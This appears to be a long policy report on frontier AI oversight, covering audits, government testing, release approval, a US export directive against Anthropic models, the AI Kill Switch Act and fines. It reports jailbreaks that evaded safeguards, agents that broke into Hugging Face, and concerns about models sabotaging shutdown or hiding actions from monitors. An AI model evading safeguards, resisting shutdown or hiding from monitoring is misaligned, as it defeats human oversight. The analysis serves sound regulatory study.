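The first official information is due on 1 January 2027, when the office must begin sending the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised and aggregated report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what covered employees have disclosed. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that both will be public. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal risk, so those may never become public in any form.

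Keeping developers anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. If the report describes an incident involving hundreds of agents, readers will know whose agents they were, so officials may leave out nearly everything of interest. The report may also contain very little because, on the state's current reading of the law, neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor the incidents at Anthropic and Meta would have to appear in it. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious incidents fell outside the definition, or that companies did not report what they should have.

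The EU may end up with better information than California, even about accidents in California, because the EU's Code calls for developers to report more. EU officials must keep this information confidential, but the AI Act allows them to share it with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision.

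## Independent testing and audits

Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports all come from the companies they describe. Independent testing and audits let outsiders examine the companies and their models directly. California and New York leave both optional, while Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

### What testers, auditors and inspectors can find

A tester, an auditor or an inspector might examine Marram, the hypothetical developer where four people spend two weeks testing whether each model can help with biological weapons. The tester tries the model and may find dangerous help that Marram's staff missed. The auditor reads Marram's framework and records to check that four people did spend two weeks on the tests. The inspector works for a regulator and can require Marram to explain why it thinks two weeks is enough.

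| | Access needed | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Use of the model, preferably with its safeguards off | Dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | Other models, later changes, and abilities that the model hides |
| Auditing a company | Unredacted documents, internal records and interviews | Broken promises, tests that never happened and weak internal controls | Dangers that the company's rules don't cover, and careful deception |
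| Inspection by a regulator | A legal power to demand documents and access to models | All of the above, including what a company would rather withhold | Whatever its staff lack the time or skill to look for |

Testers with "black-box" access to a model can only send requests and read the answers, while those with "white-box" access can also examine its weights and internal workings. "Grey-box" access falls in between. Most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing these companies. Such access is a poor basis for judging the worst case, because a filter may hide an ability that a thief with a copy of the weights could use freely.

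An accurate test can also mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. The tester may examine the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the test. It may also protect its public service well but guard its model weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and they use "audit" broadly to include tests of its models.

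Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test a model.

### Testing agreements

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, do much of the outside testing of models before release. The American body was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CSIS reports that CAISSI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models before public release. It needs no agreement to test open-weight models, and NIST, the standards agency that has housed the centre, lists an April 2026 evaluation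 of one, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The agreements are voluntary, and developers can influence what outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. Some government testers have seen internal documents and a model's written reasoning, but they rarely examine the model's internal workings.

The American centre has also had an unstable year. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, arrived in April and resigned three months later. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped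 publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The government tests these companies' systems, but it is also their customer and sometimes their opponent. In June the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, temporarily restricted Anthropic's exports after a dispute involving the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). A developer might reasonably hesitate to show its weak points to such a tester. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether politics has affected its findings. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee passed a bill in June to give the centre a basis in law. The bill could protect the centre from being abolished but would not necessarily make it independent.

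The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have outside experts test their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that this requirement went beyond the AI Act, which allows internal evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that cannot find experts could matter a great deal while qualified testers are scarce, and a company that would rather not be tested has little reason to search hard for them.

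### What outside tests have changed

The clearest public examples come from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two government institutes.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre had seen the product early but did this testing on the released version. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to engineering changes.

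Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported that testers found a "universal jailbreak" that evaded the company's detection. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic said it redesigned the safeguard instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

These cases are better evidence of changed behaviour than anything the disclosure laws have produced so far, because each links a particular finding to a particular fix. But the companies reported the fixes, and they have more reason to publicise a flaw they repaired than one they left alone. Their own staff might also have found the problems later. Neither account describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of an outside test, and no law required the testing.

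Outsiders must take much on trust even when a company cooperates. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies published evaluations. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and that no third party could reproduce the safety claims. A second laboratory can usually repeat an ordinary scientific result, but the prompts, scoring rules and model without its safeguards that it would need to repeat these tests may all be too dangerous to share.

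### How audit duties came and went

New York's RAISE Act originally required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the governor signed the bill. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. CSIS attributes both removals to industry opposition. Large developers must still describe how they use outside assessors and report how far those assessors were involved with each model.

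Independent auditors can check the many details that have to stay secret from the public, and they can test a product more critically than staff who want to ship it and may be too easily satisfied by their own tests. An auditor who visits several developers can also notice a weakness they share. In their report to California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommended a "trust but verify" approach and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

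Opponents could reply that frontier AI auditing barely exists as a profession. It has no settled standards, few people can do the work, and a careful company would pay for audits that a careless competitor avoids. A bad audit may also be worse than none if customers take it as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues concede most of this but see it as a reason to build the profession quickly.

By 2026 some of the largest companies had switched to supporting mandatory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Illinois bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Anthropic's representative said the bill formalised several measures that leading laboratories already followed voluntarily. If he was right, the law will require less change from those laboratories than from their rivals, which may be part of why they support it.

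Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would have created a market for auditors, but developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier. The more modest AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report an auditor's misconduct, but would not have required anyone to commission an audit.

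A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would make audits of large developers compulsory. The American testing centre would license the "independent verification organizations" that carry them out, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The testing centre is small and has no permanent head.

### The Illinois audit

Under Illinois's SB 315, yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The version that the state Senate passed, available on the Illinois General Assembly's website, details the terms.

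The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted copies of whatever the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

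The company has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask for access, but the text lets the company redact their copy too. If the company can justify the redaction, it could keep both the public and the state from reading an auditor's serious finding in full.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient.

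### Lessons from polluting factories and hiring software

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement can matter. State rules required many highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 factories for two years. They placed about half of them, at random, under a different system:

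- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A second team repeated some of the measurements as a check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they visited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This is rare evidence that better auditing can change companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

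Illinois has adopted none of the four. Gujarat's experience suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor, but this is harder to apply to AI. There is no agreed way to measure a model's danger or the quality of a company's controls, whereas a second team in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and an established auditing trade, while there may be only a few qualified auditors for the handful of large AI developers. Gujarat's regulator also had fixed limits and could punish the worst polluters. A regulator would have no grounds to act on an accurate report that an AI company had followed a weak framework.

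New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

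The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Nearly all the published audits were favourable, reporting that the tool selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Four-fifths, or a ratio of 0.8, is a common threshold for spotting discrimination. Employers with worse results may have dropped the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

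Illinois has closed much of this gap. A large frontier developer can't easily deny that the law applies to it, and a missing audit will be obvious. Developers therefore can't avoid audits the way New York's employers could, but they can still make them easier to pass by promising little in their frameworks.

### Four levels of assurance

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

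| Level | Time and access | Would detect | Would not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box use of one system, some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Negligence, and selective use of favourable test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
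| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, sets out four assurance levels for audits. It recommends level 1 for every frontier developer now and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. It counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. According to the paper, level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invest in it, level 3 looks very difficult, and level 4 is not yet feasible.

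A level 1 auditor largely relies on what the company says, while a level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use. Marram could pass a level 1 audit with good test records even if its staff had run the tests on an older model, but a level 2 auditor would probably notice. Illinois's SB 315 requires the auditor to describe the methods used, so a reader should at least be able to tell which of the two levels an audit resembles.

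Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle to audits than money. One audit may need experts in biology, hacking, machine learning and corporate governance, and the developers are competing to hire the same experts. The proposal estimates that a level 1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, but stresses that these figures are very uncertain. For a company that only just meets the Illinois revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

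Auditors that depend on a few big clients may not stay independent. Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors had approved false accounts, show the risk. An AI auditor might have only five or six potential clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer, limits on how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client and, at level 3, payment by someone other than the developer. They also want a public body to supervise the auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models and could win business if audits became compulsory. Legislators should therefore get advice from elsewhere on how many audits to require, though this conflict of interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

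Developers worry that an auditor with deep access could leak model weights or carry ideas to a competitor. Other industries manage this risk by having auditors work in sealed rooms or on monitored computers, and the Illinois law allows similar precautions. Alternatively, the auditor can run tests inside protected hardware, where the developer can't see the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such tools work at full scale, restrictions on note-taking will help protect secrets but also make the auditor's job harder.

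### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators within it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment.

OpenAI's July incident shows why a permanent presence might help. A tester who arrived shortly before a release would have been too late, because the warning signs appeared during training and one of the models was still unreleased when the attack happened. Someone who could read the training logs every week might have noticed the signs, though OpenAI's own staff had the same chance.

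How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on their rights to access and publish, which a pledge alone doesn't settle. If they can examine any model and publish what they find, they would come close to level 3. If the company chooses what they examine and approves what they write, they may learn little more than a level 1 auditor. Either company can also end the arrangement, as Anthropic ended its promise to pause. An evaluator who expects that may keep quiet about a small problem to keep their access in case a larger one appears.

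## Approval before release and powers to stop a model

Some governments now claim the power to stop a model's release. An evaluator inside a company can warn about a model but doesn't have that power. China reviews public AI services before they launch, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two new models for all users worldwide.

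### Who has to make the case

Licensing, registration, notification and recall all involve an authority in a release, but they place the burden of proof differently.

| Instrument | How it works | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer may not release a model until the authority approves it | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough |
| Registration | The developer enters the model in an official register before launch | Nobody, if the authority must accept a complete form; the developer, if the authority can refuse |
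| Notification | The developer tells the authority and may go ahead unless it objects | The authority, which must find grounds to object |
| Recall | The authority orders a developer to restrict or withdraw a model already in use | The authority, which must justify the order |

Suppose Marram, the hypothetical developer, runs tests that neither confirm nor rule out that its new model helps with biological weapons. Under licensing, Marram can't release the model, but under a recall power it can sell the model until an official shows that it is dangerous. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive in this way, so who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the safety standard.

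### China's review of public services

China calls its procedure filing or registration, but it works much like licensing because a service has to pass an assessment first. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the rules, which cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes public chatbots. The procedure has four steps:

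1. The provider assesses its service, using a national standard called GB/T 45654-2025.
2. It submits the assessment and information about the model to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
3. Officials review the documents and can test the service themselves.
4. If they are satisfied, the regulator registers the service, which can then open to the public.

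The standard covers 31 kinds of risk, grouped under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The underlying regulation also requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Testers ask the model at least 1,000 sample questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to pass the review.

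The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It doesn't publish when each provider applied or how many it turned away, so outsiders can't calculate how long the review takes or how often it prevents a launch.

China's binding rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control appear in a separate government framework that isn't binding. A 90% pass rate may be good enough when testing whether a chatbot avoids forbidden opinions, but a model that gave usable help with a nerve agent one time in ten would be a disaster. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt safety frameworks.

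Chinese institutions can already do some of that testing. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. The institute's concerns included how often the models helped non-professionals produce complete attack code. China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch, but it provides little evidence on whether officials can judge severe risks.

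### Thirty days of voluntary access

The Trump administration had opposed reviewing models before release until April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying that the administration might want future models released only "after they've been proven safe", a requirement that would have amounted to licensing.

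The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does three things:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability.
- A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can select those partners together with the government.
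- Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

A May draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days come before the first release to partners, so the public could wait longer. The order covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a pathogen.

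Agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement. The White House announced on 3 August that it was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A month later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the secrecy from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers prepare for it and might help attackers, but it is harder to justify hiding the start date and the rules for choosing partners.

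The order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm warns that such a developer might be less likely to win government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave developers a stronger reason to cooperate.

### The directive against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyberdefence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed:

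- *12 June:* The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
- *26 June:* The department allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos.
- *30 June:* The department lifted the controls on both models.
- *1 July:* Anthropic restored Fable worldwide.

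The controls lasted 18 days. They began as a recall, but Anthropic then needed the department's permission to offer the models to foreigners, which moved the burden of proof to the company. In effect, the government had imposed a licence on a frontier model less than two weeks after ruling out compulsory licensing in the order. The directive didn't contradict the order, because the order ruled out licensing only under its own section and the directive relied on a different law.

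The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters normally restrict sales of items such as chipmaking equipment to particular customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

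Neither fits well. The second concerns particular countries and users, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. It is also doubtful that someone who prompts a model and reads its answer has received an export. The department had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

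The government's best reply is that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this reply weak, because the regulations don't treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the code from the program. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thought that answers useful for cyberattacks might count as controlled technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had little left to overturn.

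The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

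The directive still changed what Anthropic did. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but that also refuses more harmless requests for help with code. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help the testers and computing power for their research. The link between government action and company conduct is clearer here than for any of the disclosure laws. It is much less clear whether the directive made anyone safer, because Anthropic says an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

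On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI also restricted its next release, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step". It had just seen the government force a competitor's main product off the market, though it might have agreed anyway.

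### Withdrawal under the AI Act

Developers don't need approval to release a model in the EU, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and to fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

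Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may then discuss the results with the provider, who can offer commitments for the Commission to make binding. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. Where necessary, it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

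This gives a company much more opportunity to respond than Anthropic had on the evening of 12 June. It is also slower, which would matter if criminals were already using the model. Neither approach works well for open-weight models, because people who already had the weights would keep them even if the Commission made the developer take down the official download.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order to stop a model is useful only if the company can carry it out. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer state bills it examined. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the idea in Congress by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

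The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company that offers them earns at least $500 million a year from them. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists what such a company would have to be able to do, including:

- stop the model from accepting new requests;
- cut off particular users;
- reduce the model's computing power;
- disable individual capabilities;
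- shut the model down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) would require the order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company that defied the order could be fined $20 million a day.

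These triggers are far less severe than the harms in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and some require no harm at all. Yet the bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The bill was still in committee in late November.

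In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said officials were more likely to misuse the power to order a shutdown than to stop an attack with it. He also predicted a "false baseline of safety", in which companies would meet the government's standard and do no more. The objection about misuse is stronger against the power to order a shutdown than against the duty to build a shutdown mechanism, because a company could need the mechanism in an emergency of its own.

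### The argument for licensing

OpenAI openly supported licensing of powerful models in 2023. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that they follow a fair and transparent process set out in law. The argument for licensing has four premises:

1. A frontier model could cause severe harm.
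2. Tests can detect the danger beforehand.
3. Release is the right moment to act.
4. A regulator can judge the results.

Most people in this debate accept that severe harm is possible, though they disagree about how likely it is. Requiring a licence before release can be worthwhile even if the probability is low, because recalling a model after it has caused fifty deaths does not undo them.

The case that tests can detect the danger is weaker. Before Fable's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Within three days of the release, the US government was treating a technique the testers had missed as a national emergency. The industry had no agreed way to tell whether the testers had overlooked something serious or officials had overreacted to something minor. Anthropic is now drafting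 a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people could find it.

Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and approve the other 2 dangerous ones. Supporters of licensing could accept 19 unnecessary delays in order to stop 8 disasters. The 2 dangerous models that were approved might be a bigger problem, because a licence, like a bad audit, could give customers false confidence.

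Whether release is the right time to require approval depends on the danger. It suits the risk of criminal misuse, because criminals can't use a model before they have access to it, unless they steal it. For an open-weight model, release is also the last point at which a regulator can act. But a release licence would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model. To prevent that kind of harm, a regulator would need to control training, testing or internal use. This would be far more intrusive, because it would involve officials in a company's daily research.

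A release licence can also come too early. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers keep changing the safeguards, so the product may soon differ from the one the regulator approved. The regulator would therefore need the power to recall a model as well.

The June directive is the best recent evidence of how an American regulator would judge models, and it is discouraging. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic months earlier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Amazon's finding was real, so this doesn't prove a political motive, but a company in Anthropic's position couldn't tell which standard it had to meet. A law with published criteria and a right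 of appeal would reduce this problem.

Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Government testers need computing power and expertise, and Anthropic has offered them both, along with tests it has written. That probably improves their work, but it also lets a developer influence how the government judges it. Licensing tends to favour established companies, which can handle months of paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. This may be one reason some established companies support licensing.

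### Delay, avoided harm and the example of medicines

The June directive provides the clearest measure of delay. Fable's users, including people defending computer systems, lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Under the voluntary order, a review can take up to 30 days. If a developer released a better model every three months, a 30-day review would equal a third of the time each model spends as the developer's best product.

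There is no comparable evidence of harm avoided, partly because when a block succeeds there is no harm to observe. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that the directive prevented, and China doesn't publish what its reviews have stopped.

Medicine regulators have had the same problem, but have sometimes been able to compare countries. In the early 1960s an American official withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative, while it was sold in many other countries. Thousands of children in those countries were born with severe limb defects, while the United States had very few cases. Researchers studying AI will rarely get such a clear comparison. A model released in one country can attack computers in another, so a country that refused approval might suffer the same harm as one that granted it.

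Drug approval shows how putting the burden of proof on companies can produce evidence. Companies run large, expensive trials because they can't sell a new medicine without them, and a licensing law could make AI developers test more thoroughly for the same reason. But a drug trial compares what happens to patients who get the medicine with what happens to those who don't. No one can run a trial like that for catastrophes, so an AI regulator would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how well a model answers questions about pathogens. A developer may also update its model within weeks of approval, while an approved drug stays chemically the same.

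## Fines, lawsuits, liability and insurance

Unlike licensing, fines and lawsuits come after a model's release, so they make AI safer only if companies expect them and plan accordingly. By December 2026, no authority appeared to have fined a developer under a frontier AI law. California had sued OpenAI, but under consumer protection and nuisance laws that are decades older than frontier models.

### When a fine deters

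In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that offenders weigh what they gain from an offence against the likely punishment. For a company, this means that a fine deters a breach if

p × q × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority detects the breach, q is the chance that it then imposes a fine, F is the size of the fine and G is what the company gains.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). For a developer with $20 billion in annual worldwide turnover, that is 0.005% of turnover. The EU AI Act's maximum for the same developer is 3% of turnover, or $600 million.

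When New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed a bill with caps ten times as high. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing cost $1 billion.

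Suppose Marram, the hypothetical developer, has grown to $20 billion in turnover. Its framework now promises a month of testing before each release, and skipping that month would earn it an extra $50 million. Marram puts the chance of detection at 20% and the chance of a fine after detection at 50%, so the overall chance of a fine is 10%.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Violations needed to cancel the gain |
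|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | 500 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $100,000, then $300,000 | 168 |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | 1 |

Even if Marram were certain to be caught, one fine under SB 53 would take back only 2% of what it gained. The EU's maximum fine would deter Marram, but only narrowly. If Marram expected a fine of $450 million, or put the overall chance of a fine at 8%, it would skip the tests. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, and they can be slow. The European Commission opened its first formal case under another EU technology law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2023, and fined it €120 million two years later.

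The number of violations can matter more than the cap on the fine for each one. SB 53 sets that cap but has no rule for counting violations. If Marram's framework promises 40 tests and the company runs none of them, a court could count one violation or 40. The chance of a fine matters just as much, and it depends on how many people are checking for violations. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed California's compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Each will come with a report that someone in the Attorney General's office would have to read.

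A company that breaks the law risks more than a fine. A large customer may leave after a scandal, and a court can order the company to change how it works. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, which is the best argument that SB 53 deters violations more than its fines alone would. But a company faces these costs only if somebody detects the breach.

### Requests, subpoenas and new staff

The Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026, and the AI Office issued requests for information that same month. It later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such requests are an early step and don't imply that a company has broken the law. But the Commission can fine a company for refusing one, so officials can learn about its conduct without first proving a breach.

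New York announced an enforcement unit in November, before its law took effect. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had planned a year earlier to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Enforcers need technologists to judge whether a developer's tests were too easy, although a lawyer can spot a missing model report.

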